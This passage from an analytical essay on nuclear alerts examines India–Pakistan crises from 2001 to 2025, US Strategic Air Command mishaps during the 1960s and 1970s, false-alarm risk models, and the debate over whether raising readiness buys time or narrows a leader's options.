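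After Kaluchak there were also reports of unusual activity around Pakistan's nuclear sites and of missiles being moved, though Yusuf and Zeb call the missile reports unconfirmed. Musharraf, by then Pakistan's ruler, said in June that no sane person could even think of nuclear war.

In January, Kidwai had told visiting Italian scientists what might lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons:

- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
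- India destroys a large part of its army or air force.
- India strangles its economy.
- India destabilizes the country politically.

Yusuf and Zeb think Kidwai meant to reassure foreigners that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons early in a war. The list also suggests that Pakistan could keep its warheads in storage for a while. Most of the disasters on it would take days or longer, which might leave time to assemble weapons after the fighting began.

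The governments made it hard for each other to check any of this. India recalled its ambassador, and the two armies did not use the hotline between their directors of military operations. The governments still exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities on January 1, as they did every year.

Public threats can be a misleading sign of readiness. Musharraf made one of his most explicit threats in December 2002, after the danger had passed and the armies were going home. He said that if Indian troops had crossed the border, the result would not have been a conventional war.

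In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood argues that India and Pakistan raise fears of nuclear war mostly through rhetoric, not by raising their alert levels. Yusuf, a former Pakistani national security adviser, broadly agrees. He and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing nuclear weapons for use in any of the five crises they studied. This agreement between former officials from both sides is reassuring, although both have reason to present their own country as responsible. The earliest of the five crises was in 2001, so the study leaves out Kargil and the strongest allegation against Pakistan.

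### A hoax in 2008 and mutual suspicion in 2019

Pakistan raised the readiness of its conventional forces in response to a false warning in November 2008. While terrorists from Pakistan were still attacking Mumbai, President Asif Ali Zardari took a telephone call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened an imminent attack. The caller was a militant in a Pakistani jail. The confusion lasted for hours, until the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, established that the call was a hoax. Yusuf and Zeb found no nuclear threats by either government in that crisis.

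In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Twelve days later, Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. The next day Pakistan struck back, shot down an Indian aircraft and captured its pilot. It also convened its National Command Authority. A Pakistani military spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means".

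The Indian navy later announced that the ships it deployed in the crisis had included "nuclear submarines". As with Trump's announcement in 2025, it was unclear whether they carried nuclear weapons. Indian media reported that India had also prepared missiles to strike Pakistan if it did not release the pilot. India denied this at the time, but Ajay Bisaria, its ambassador in Islamabad during the crisis, later called the threat credible and said that Pakistan knew of nine missiles. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistani leaders did not think India would put nuclear warheads on the missiles.

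Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, described much more alarm in his 2023 memoir. He wrote that an Indian official had told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for a strike, and that Pakistan's army chief denied this but suspected India of doing the same. American diplomats then spent hours persuading each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Pompeo had an interest in making his diplomacy look important, but Yusuf and Zeb also write that the United States had to convince both sides that neither was planning a nuclear deployment. If so, India and Pakistan each had a false alarm about the other in 2019, and American officials corrected both.

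### May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan. On May 3, Pakistan test-fired a nuclear-capable Abdali missile. On May 7, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Over the next two days, the countries attacked each other with drones. Overnight on May 9–10, India hit at least 11 military sites, including several air bases, according to the political scientist Christopher Clary in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

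Kristensen and Korda believe that some of these bases have nuclear missions. One target, Nur Khan, is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, whose offices are more than a kilometer from the airfield. India seems to have aimed at Pakistan's conventional air power, and the Stimson Center paper finds no good evidence that it attacked a nuclear site. But the officers responsible for Pakistan's warheads could not be sure how far India's strikes would go, and Indian media reported that intercepted messages showed Pakistani worries about further strikes on command systems.

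American officials were already worried before those strikes. On May 8 Vice President J. D. Vance had called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, after the administration received what CNN's sources called "alarming intelligence". These are the main events that followed, in Pakistani time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **May 9** | |
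| About 9 p.m. | Vance calls Modi |
| **May 10** | |
| About 2:30 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan |
| 7:30 a.m. | Reuters reports that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif has called a meeting of the NCA |
| About 8 a.m. | Washington announces that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| By 10:30 a.m. | Pakistan's defense minister says no NCA meeting is scheduled |
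| 3 p.m. | The two directors of military operations agree on a ceasefire |
| 4:55 p.m. | Trump announces the ceasefire |

Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. It may have shown Pakistan preparing the conventional ballistic missiles it fired that night. Clary doubts that this alone would have changed American policy so abruptly and raises the possibility that the United States saw changes in Pakistan's nuclear readiness. If so, those changes began at least ten hours before the public heard of an NCA meeting, and other governments would be wrong to treat such a meeting as the start of an alert. But the nuclear explanation is a guess, and the conventional missile preparations seem at least as likely an explanation.

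Accounts of the NCA meeting also conflict. The military told reporters that Sharif had called it. The defense minister said it had never happened and that people should treat nuclear use as "a very distant possibility". Yusuf and Zeb write that Sharif called the meeting and then canceled it, which fits both the announcement and the denial. Clary suggests that Pakistani leaders wanted more time to work on a ceasefire.

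The announcement may have been meant mainly for Washington. Rubio's call to Munir could have been a response to it, but the call came very soon afterwards, and Vance had already been worried since the previous evening. Rubio told each government that the other would stop if it did. India says it and Pakistan agreed to the ceasefire without American mediation. Both accounts are partly true, since Rubio did much of the persuading and the two military directors settled the terms by telephone.

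### False reports of a nuclear alert

Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, write that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media hours after India's strikes on May 10. They cite only a commentary published that July on the website Modern Diplomacy, and do not identify the clip, the commander or anyone who was fooled by it. Without original reporting, this is not good evidence that the recording existed, let alone that it affected either government. The case would be important if confirmed, because a convincing fake could have led India to raise its own readiness.

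Another false nuclear story is better documented. Social media users claimed that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, and caused a radiation leak. At least one of the videos they shared dated from 2015. The Indian air force denied attacking the site. Kristensen and colleagues think local videos suggest at least one explosion there, possibly unintentional, but report no sign of damage.

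Even without fakes, Indian officials had conflicting statements to interpret that morning. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and within about three hours a minister denied it.

### When would they have to start?

Suppose it takes six hours to assemble a warhead, move it and mate it to a missile (the real figure is secret). Six minutes of tactical warning would be far too little, so a government that wanted armed missiles before an attack would have to give the order on strategic warning, perhaps while diplomats were still talking.

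In recent crises, Pakistan has had plenty of warning of Indian conventional strikes. They came 12 days after the Pulwama bombing and 15 days after the Pahalgam killings, and in 2025 Pakistani authorities had time to reduce the number of people at likely targets. But a terrorist attack in Kashmir is very weak evidence that India is planning to attack Pakistan's nuclear forces. If Pakistan readied its warheads after every such terrorist attack, it would have to keep them ready for weeks, usually unnecessarily.

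Moving the warheads could also provoke an attack, because India might see convoys leaving a depot as preparation to fire. It might then ready its own weapons or consider attacking the convoys before they dispersed. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that in a future crisis India may hint at strikes on Pakistan's nuclear weapons and command system. Such hints would give Pakistan a reason to move its warheads sooner.

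Whether it makes sense to wait before readying nuclear weapons depends on what they are for. India promises to use them only in retaliation, so it does not need to fire within minutes. If enough warheads and missiles survived an attack, crews could put them together afterwards. Pakistan could do the same after a nuclear attack, but it also wants to be able to stop an invasion. For that, it would have to ready its short-range weapons before Indian troops overran the weapons' bases.

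Each government also seems to have expected the other to hold back. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) describes a "mutual confidence" that neither side will humiliate the other completely or resort to nuclear weapons. That may be why they could leave most of their warheads in storage even as their armies fought. Pakistan would find it harder to keep that confidence if India regularly bombed air bases that have nuclear missions.

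Armed submarines could let India wait longer, because some of its weapons would already be assembled and hard for Pakistan to find. Pakistan is still developing and testing its sea-based weapons, so for now it would have to rely on warheads that crews can move by road or air.

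## What does a higher alert cost in safety and control?

Locking a warhead in a depot keeps it from being dropped by accident or fired without authorization. Raising readiness removes some of that protection. Crews move more weapons, work long hours, and follow procedures they have mostly only rehearsed. Commanders may also drop checks that would slow a launch, because an alert is meant to save time. No alert is known to have caused a nuclear explosion or an unauthorized launch, but American alerts have led to a series of mishaps that nobody had planned for.

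### Can discipline make an alert safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow called some accidents "normal" because nobody can design them out of certain systems. The parts of these systems interact in unforeseen ways, and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). An alert should make both problems worse, since it involves more weapons and units and leaves less time to correct mistakes.

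Other researchers think well-run organizations can do dangerous work with very few accidents. Their usual example is the aircraft carrier, where young sailors launch and land jets on a crowded deck. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what these researchers recommend, including backup systems, a strong safety culture, constant training, learning from near misses, and authority for the people closest to a problem. SAC did many of these things. Sagan tested both theories against SAC's record and found that Perrow's explained more of it.

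Backup systems show why the two sides disagree. On November 24, 1961, SAC's headquarters lost contact with NORAD and with all three of its missile warning radars. Crews across the country started their bombers' engines. The supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated, according to a list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation that draws heavily on Sagan. But one backup worked. The crew of a B-52 flying near the radar at Thule, Greenland, radioed the station and reported that there had been no attack.

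Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the lessons of high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Those lessons seem especially hard to apply to alerts, because a carrier's crew can get better at launching aircraft by doing it every day, but SAC went to DEFCON 2 only once.

### Three mishaps in October 1962

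Around midnight on October 25, 1962, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The figure was a bear, but the alarm triggered others at bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it set off the klaxon for launching F-106A interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. DEFCON 3 ruled out practice alerts, so the pilots thought war had begun. Officers telephoned Duluth and learned of the mistake, and a car raced out to stop the aircraft as they started down the runway.

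The rule against drills was sensible, but it meant that pilots who heard a klaxon could rule out a drill, the most likely innocent explanation. Dan Barry, one of the pilots, later said they had never flown with a nuclear weapon on board (quoted in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World*, 2021). The interceptors could not have reached the Soviet Union, so the main dangers were a crash or an attack on a friendly aircraft.

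During the Cuban missile crisis, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten long-range test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Connor reported in *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*. Crews launched the tenth, an unarmed Atlas, over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on October 26 because its test was scheduled for then. Political leaders in Washington did not know about the launch, Sagan writes in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). If Soviet intelligence had known about the nine warheads, it might have mistaken the test for an attack. No equipment failed, and no safeguard stopped the launch, but the Soviet Union had no warning satellites in 1962 and may not have seen it.

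SAC took a more deliberate risk at Malmstrom in Montana, where contractors had not finished testing the first ten Minuteman missiles. General Power told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them. A launch was supposed to require commands from two control centers, but Malmstrom had finished only one. *Building Malmstrom’s Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) describes how Andrus's crews wired the critical part of a second launch unit into that center, so that two crews in the same room could turn four keys at once.

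SAC tried to make up for the missing check. It had engineers assess the chance of an accidental launch, kept the silo lids shut and disconnected the charges that would blow them open. A missile fired by mistake would have exploded in its silo. Before an intentional launch, maintenance workers would have had to reconnect the charges and drive away quickly.

Accounts differ on how much protection was left. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says that crews put the launch-enabling equipment and codes in the silo because they had no guards to protect them on the way from storage, and that one person could therefore physically have launched a missile. According to Connor, Sagan told a conference that officers had given themselves the ability to launch without authorization, and that the evidence was altered before an investigation. Hallsell says that SAC's commander asked for the workaround and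 that it still required two crews. He gives more technical detail, but he is the wing's own historian and does not address the alleged cover-up.

Many people at Malmstrom were working 16-hour days, and the maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. Andrus later said that being 99 percent sure of avoiding an accidental launch was not enough when a mistake could start a world war. SAC took this risk to add ten missiles to a force with about 2,900 weapons ready. The first missile went on alert on October 27, and all ten were ready five days later, after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw from Cuba.

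### Crashes during airborne alert

SAC's airborne alert gave crews the daily practice that high-reliability researchers recommend, but it also made crashes more likely. In 1961 a B-52 lost a wing over North Carolina and two nuclear bombs fell to the ground. Several safety devices failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

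On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares, Spain, killing seven airmen. Three of its four hydrogen bombs fell on land, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. The fourth sank in the Mediterranean, and the navy took almost three months to recover it.

Two years later, on January 21, 1968, fire broke out aboard a B-52 near Thule. The crew bailed out, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives again went off and spread plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

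The Thule bomber was also one of three ways NORAD kept in contact with the warning radar, along with a direct radio link and a sensor that would report the flash of a nuclear explosion. If one of the bombs had exploded close to the base, the sensor would have reported the blast and both radio links would have gone dead. Officers in the United States would have had good reason to think that the Soviet Union had attacked. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the map of flight routes the president had approved showed none near Thule.

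In *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, Leitenberg (1995) doubts that an accidental explosion would have led to war. He points out that none of half a dozen major American studies in the 1980s covered the possibility. But the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had stopped flying armed bombers by then, so those studies are weak evidence about the danger in 1968.

### Workmen and generals in 1973

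At 4:48 p.m. Washington time on October 25, 1973, with Strategic Air Command (SAC) at DEFCON 3, the klaxon sounded in the bomber crews' quarters at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan. Crews went to their aircraft and started the engines before the command post called them back. According to SAC's chronology, workmen had accidentally set off the klaxon while working on another klaxon at the base softball field. Even if the bombers had taken off, their crews would have needed a further order to attack.

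Strategic Air Command (SAC) was short of generals during the same alert, which was a bigger problem for control. If the general aboard its airborne command post lost contact with SAC's commander, that general became responsible for launching the force. A second general, aboard a backup aircraft from Ellsworth or another base, was next in line. SAC's plan for DEFCON 3 called for eight extra generals for these duties, five at headquarters and three at Ellsworth. In December 1973 SAC cut the number to six and assigned the duty to specific jobs, so that everyone would know in advance who had to go. High-reliability researchers would approve of SAC learning from the shortage this way, although SAC discovered the problem only in a real crisis.

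### Who could have used the weapons?

Dispersal protects aircraft from attack but leaves senior officers with less direct control over them. In October 1962 the Air Force moved fighters from Malmstrom to a civilian airfield in Billings. When an American U-2 strayed over Siberia later that week, F-102A interceptors with nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to escort it home. Any of their pilots could have fired one alone. Sagan told Racket that with single-pilot aircraft like the F-106, only the pilot's determination and training prevented a launch.

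Senior officers also acted on their own. General Norstad kept NATO off alert in 1962, but several subordinate commanders raised readiness at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain, largely because the American air commander, General Truman Landon, had started preparing on October 17. The head of Britain's Bomber Command had his nuclear forces ready to launch within 15 minutes, although neither the prime minister nor the defense minister had authorized the higher readiness.

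Some American commanders also had predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing major Soviet military action, and unable to reach the president, could start a nuclear war "on his own initiative". Predelegation is meant to stop an enemy from preventing retaliation by killing the president or cutting communications. It becomes more dangerous during an alert because commanders have more weapons ready and more reason to think that the conditions for using that authority have been met.

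### What locks have changed

American nuclear weapons had no coded electronic locks before 1962, and some did not even have padlocks. Harold Brown, who helped develop the new controls and later became defense secretary, recalled that the government had relied on military discipline to prevent unauthorized use. He said the Cuban crisis sped up the move to mechanical controls. The military began adding them to shorter-range weapons in 1963 and 1964, and later to most long-range ones.

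Minuteman crews could still unlock their missiles without outside help for years afterwards. Blair (2015), the former missile launch officer, writes that until 1977 the unlock code was eight zeros, already set on the panel. The Air Force told Congress that such a code had never been used, but Blair quotes the Air Force's own 1973 technical manual, which gives the zeros as the normal setting. From 1977, crews needed a code that would arrive with the launch order. SAC made this change so that one crew member would be allowed to sleep on duty, which Blair says crews were already doing.

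A lock prevents unauthorized use of a weapon only until someone sends out the code. If leaders released codes early in a crisis because they feared losing contact with their forces, they would again be relying on those forces' discipline. Locks also don't prevent crashes, but safer warhead designs, less sensitive explosives and the end of bomber alert in 1991 have reduced that danger.

Bomber crews therefore have less everyday experience with live weapons than crews did in the 1960s, and an alert would require them to load many in a day. In 2007, with no alert deadline to meet, a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew thought were unarmed.

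### Is a false alarm more dangerous during an alert?

Sensors produce false alarms with or without an alert, as on October 28, 1962, when New Jersey radar operators running a test tape reported a missile about to hit Florida. In a crisis, officers may need less evidence to believe a false alarm. According to Blair, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, one faulty sensor could therefore be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD was even prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

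To estimate the danger, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a model of the United States and Russia. It treats false alarms as random events that arrive at a steady average rate. For each one, it estimates the chance that officers take it seriously enough to tell a leader and that the leader then launches. These are the most important assumptions:

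| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis in a given year | 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba, 1962 |
| Routine checks of a possible missile launch | 43 to 255 a year | American figures, 1977–83 |
| More serious alarms | None or two a year | American figures, 1977–83 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a convincing false alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 percent, all equally likely | No known cases |
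| The same chance in calm times | One in three on average | One case, in 1995, with no launch |

The model assumes that in calm times both satellites and radar must report an attack, but that in a crisis one routine signal may be enough if officers cannot explain it in time. The chance that a signal is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time needed to explain one, about 3.5 minutes. If a president has 20 minutes, 0.3 percent of signals are left unexplained, compared with 40 percent if the missile seems to come from a nearby submarine and there are only 3.25 minutes.

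Barrett and colleagues put the average risk of a mistaken launch at 2 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. No mistaken launch started a war between 1975 and 2012, but this is a weak test of their estimates because it would rule out only those above about 8 percent a year.

About half of the estimated risk comes from crises, although the inputs imply that the two countries spend an average of only 14 hours a year in one. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. The same figures imply that a single crisis has very roughly a one in three chance of ending in a mistaken launch, which seems too high. This is largely because the estimate assumes that leaders have, on average, a one in two chance of launching on a convincing false alarm, a figure used only because there is no evidence either way. If the true chance were one in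 100, the risk from crises would be a fiftieth as large.

The model also doesn't separate the effect of an alert from that of the crisis that prompted it. Moving both countries' missile submarines away from each other's coasts cut its median estimate from 0.9 percent a year to 0.3 percent, so an alert that sent submarines closer would probably increase the danger. Alerting bombers could reduce it, because a president who knows they have dispersed has less reason to launch before an attack lands. But missiles in silos are just as vulnerable during an alert as before it, so the pressure to launch them on warning would remain.

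## Does an alert narrow a leader's later options?

Officials who order an alert usually think they are keeping their options open, since they can stand the forces down if the danger passes. Critics argue that an alert can start a chain of reactions that neither government knows how to stop. The disagreement is about crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other will. An alert can strengthen crisis stability by making weapons harder to destroy, or weaken it by frightening the other side.

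### The case that alerts narrow choices

Critics often start with the summer of 1914, when each European army's mobilization gave its neighbors a reason to mobilize. Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* compares these "interlocking alerts" to ratchets, which moved Europe toward war step by step and could not be reversed. He thought nuclear forces could move countries toward war in the same way but much faster, because the superpowers had connected their warning sensors so closely to their weapons. In 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip led American crews to ready about 100 B-52s for takeoff. Each superpower's sensors also watched the other's forces, so Bracken saw the two arsenals as, in some respects, one system.

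An alert could narrow a leader's choices in four ways. The most direct is that the adversary alerts its own forces in response. In *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, written in the late 1980s, Hermann pointed out that the superpowers had never pushed each other up through successive alert levels. He feared they might in future, because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons and might no longer let an American alert go unanswered.

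High readiness also wears out crews and delays maintenance. A leader who expects the forces to be less ready next month may want to settle the crisis before then. This pressure builds slowly, though. In 1962, SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 for four weeks, and it kept many of its bombers on ground alert for years.

Standing down can be harder than going on alert. Hermann argued that whichever side stood down first would be more vulnerable for a time, and that two hostile governments would struggle to arrange to stand down together. Thomas Schelling similarly argued in *Arms and Influence* that mobilization in 1914 was both hard and dangerous to stop once it had started. A leader may also worry that standing down without a concession will look like giving in.

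The last mechanism is the war plan. A president in a hurry will probably choose from options that planners have already prepared, which assume that certain forces are ready. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the first unified American war plan, approved in 1960, included a preemptive strike for use on strategic warning. The dispersal of Soviet nuclear forces was one of the signs that might justify such a strike, so a Soviet precaution could have brought the option to the president's attention. After hearing how many Americans would die in the Soviet response, President Kennedy said preemption was "not possible for us", but the option stayed in the plan.

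In the late 1970s Defense Secretary Harold Brown wanted an option to launch only land-based missiles if the country came under attack. Strategic Air Command persuaded him that the response also had to include bombers and submarines to achieve the war plan's objectives. Brown and Lewis quote a 1985 warning by Bruce Blair about "institutionalized predispositions to respond quickly and massively". Alerting more forces makes the largest attacks in the plan easier to carry out, though it doesn't oblige a president to use those forces.

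### How two cautious governments could frighten each other

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments could reason their way into a war that neither wanted, because each feared the other's fear. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he compared the problem to a gunfight. His imaginary survivor explains that he had to shoot in self-defense because his opponent "was about to kill me in self-defense".

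Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its adversary is planning to attack. It believes the adversary would raise its alert level in 90 percent of cases if it were planning an attack and in 30 percent if it were not. Seeing an alert therefore triples the odds that an attack is planned, from 2:98 to 6:98. The government responds by raising its own readiness, and the adversary takes another step. If each of the adversary's steps triples the odds, they reach 54:98 after three steps, a probability of about 36 percent.

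When an adversary is responding to the government's own alert, its steps add little evidence that it plans to attack, and it is a mistake to treat each one as fresh evidence. Suppose the adversary would match an alert 95 percent of the time if it were planning an attack and 90 percent of the time if it were merely being careful. Each matching step then multiplies the odds that it is planning an attack by only about 1.06.

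| Enemy steps so far | Estimate if the government ignores its own alerts | Estimate if it allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| One | 6% | 2.1% |
| Two | 16% | 2.2% |
| Three | 36% | 2.3% |

In the right-hand column, the government would learn more if the adversary did nothing. An adversary planning to attack would do nothing 5 percent of the time, and one that was only being careful would do nothing 10 percent of the time. Inaction would therefore halve the odds that the adversary was planning to attack, bringing the estimate down to about 1 percent.

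To make this allowance, analysts need to know about their own side's military moves, as Grabo recommended. They also have to distinguish the adversary's reactions from coincidences. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, according to Bracken, American commanders received four alarming reports in one night, including unidentified jets over Turkey and 100 Soviet fighters over Syria. The jets turned out to be swans, and the reported 100 fighters a smaller escort for the Syrian president's flight home. A general at the White House feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan.

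Calculating the risk correctly gives a government limited protection, because its adversary may be making the mistake shown in the middle column. If the adversary has wrongly raised its estimate of the risk to 36 percent, it may be thinking about striking first, which would make the true risk higher than 2.3 percent. Governments could reduce this danger by telling each other what they are doing and why, but an adversary that already suspects an attack may not believe them.

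### The case that alerts buy time

The opposing argument, which starts from the same fear, is that an alert can give a leader more time to decide. Schelling thought that if each side's weapons could survive an attack, neither would be strongly tempted to strike first or need to react quickly to what might be a false alarm. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack could be as useful as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. Dispersing bombers and sending submarines to sea makes them more likely to survive, so a president who has done this can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

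In *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, Deaile and Mauroni (2015) apply this reasoning to silo missiles on everyday alert. An attacker would need more than 500 weapons to destroy the 450 silos the United States then had. If those missiles were off alert and submarine warheads were in storage, a few weapons aimed at three bomber bases and two submarine bases could largely disarm the United States. They also argue that a president who doubts the warning can wait for clear evidence rather than decide within minutes.

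A group that included retired General James Cartwright, a former head of STRATCOM, said that alert missiles put "a severe constraint on presidential deliberation and choice" (quoted in Kristensen and McKinzie, *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2012 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR). By the group's account, warning officers may have three minutes to assess an alarm, commanders may have 30 seconds to brief the president, and the president would then have at most 12 minutes to decide. But Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that a land-based missile "gives the President the most time to consider options" because it can launch promptly.

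Payne is right that a president can decide later with a missile that launches in minutes than with one that needs hours of preparation. But the president still has to decide before enemy warheads reach the silo, a deadline that doesn't apply to dispersed bombers or submarines at sea. The argument that alerts give a leader more time is therefore much stronger for bombers and submarines than for missiles in silos.

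Survivable forces give leaders more time to decide, but this helps only if leaders plan to use it. President Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States did not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", although the policy was also meant to keep Soviet planners uncertain. Brown and Lewis want presidents to go further and order the military to plan and practice for retaliation that would take place over days. Without such plans, the military could still offer a president mostly quick-launch options, even with every submarine at sea.

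### The re-alerting race

The same disagreement appears in the debate over de-alerting, which means making nuclear weapons slower to launch, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. Opponents fear that in a crisis two de-alerted countries would race to restore their forces, and one would attack before the other had finished. The Obama administration gave this reason in 2010 for keeping American alert rates unchanged. Britain had argued in 1998 that if it stopped keeping a submarine at sea, sending one out during a crisis could make the crisis worse.

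Kristensen and McKinzie call the race a "straw man", because the United States and Russia already plan to ready many more weapons in a crisis. They argue that if a race to raise readiness would be dangerous after de-alerting, it is dangerous now. Their argument is a good reply to officials who defend the current posture, but it doesn't show that the race would be safe.

Their own estimates suggest one reason to worry. In 2012, Russia would have needed 943 warheads to attack all American nuclear forces but had only 893 on alert. It would have had to put more on alert before such an attack, so American analysts who saw Russia raising readiness could not have ruled out that it was preparing a first strike.

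To test the race, Kristensen and McKinzie imagined two countries, red and blue, each with ten silo missiles carrying ten warheads apiece. All the missiles are off alert when a crisis begins, and blue finishes putting its missiles back on alert first. It fires two of them, aiming two warheads at each red silo, with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one red missile survives, with enough warheads to hit ten of blue's cities.

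Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that even in this unusually unstable case, striking first carries an unacceptable risk. That is true if blue's alternative is peace, but in Schelling's trap blue thinks red may be about to attack. Suppose blue considers any nuclear attack on its cities equally disastrous and expects one if red strikes first. Striking first then carries a 40 percent chance of disaster, and the risk of waiting equals blue's estimate of the chance that red will attack. If blue ignores its own alerts, as in the earlier example, that estimate is 36 percent after red's third step and 62 percent after its fourth. After the fourth step, striking first looks safer than waiting, even though red may only have been copying blue.

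The danger is greatest during the race. Once red's missiles are ready, it may be able to launch them before blue's warheads arrive, so blue has less to gain from attacking. Blue also has less to gain when each red missile carries fewer warheads. Blue used 20 warheads to attack 100. If each red missile had carried one, as American silo missiles now do, blue would have used 20 to attack only ten.

Real arsenals are also far larger. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that if every American and Russian strategic weapon in 2012 had been off alert, 88 American and 37 Russian silo warheads would have survived a surprise attack. They calculated that 37 Russian warheads exploding over American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. Retaliation on that scale would be almost certain, so striking first would make sense only to a leader who was nearly sure the other side was about to attack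 and who expected to limit the damage by going first. The race is more worrying for countries with small forces in known places, especially if they keep their warheads in storage.

As a first step, Kristensen and McKinzie proposed removing the warheads from two-thirds of American silo missiles and from Russia's aging SS-19s. That would have left 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert, enough that neither side would have had to race to put the removed warheads back. They also point out that the United States took its bombers and shipboard nuclear weapons off alert in the early 1990s without causing instability. This is encouraging, but relations were improving at the time, which made instability less likely.

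### Do alerts work as signals?

An alert might be worth some risk if it reliably made adversaries back down. Most research on this is about compellence, the use of threats to make another government change what it is doing. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 19 cases of nuclear brinkmanship since 1945. Fuhrmann told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that in nine of them, the government making the threats failed to get what it wanted. He also said that foreign policy signals "are garbled all the time".

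Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, use a stricter definition. They count only ten cases in which a state combined a demand with an explicit or implied threat of nuclear use, and judge that three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, a Soviet threat to China in 1969 and the American threat over Cuba in 1962. Ten cases are too few for a reliable success rate. Even if they were a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Only the Cuban case clearly involved a large nuclear alert, and Downes and Glaser think both sides got some of what they wanted.

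Other researchers are more optimistic. Matthew Kroenig looked at 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. Downes and Glaser object that most crises in such datasets involved no nuclear threat at all. They also think the size of the arsenals is usually no guide to the outcome. A government that expected to lose would normally have given way earlier, so those still in the crisis tend to be well matched. The result then depends on what each learns about the other's determination. On this view, an alert can succeed by showing how much a government cares, but its leaders can't know beforehand whether it will.

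The largest relevant study is *What Is Escalation?* (2024), by Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues. They broke written accounts of 475 international crises into sequences of events and trained a model to predict how many events remained before each crisis ended. Mobilizations and weapons tests tended to come early in a crisis, and heavy fighting near the end. The results supported neither the theory that firmness deters opponents nor the theory that it provokes them.

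That study is weak evidence about nuclear alerts because it covers military alerts in general and its findings are correlations. Governments usually mobilize early in a crisis, so mobilizations would come before more trouble even if they caused none of it. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), another standard dataset, which covers militarized disputes, codes a nuclear alert as a display of force, one level below a clash.

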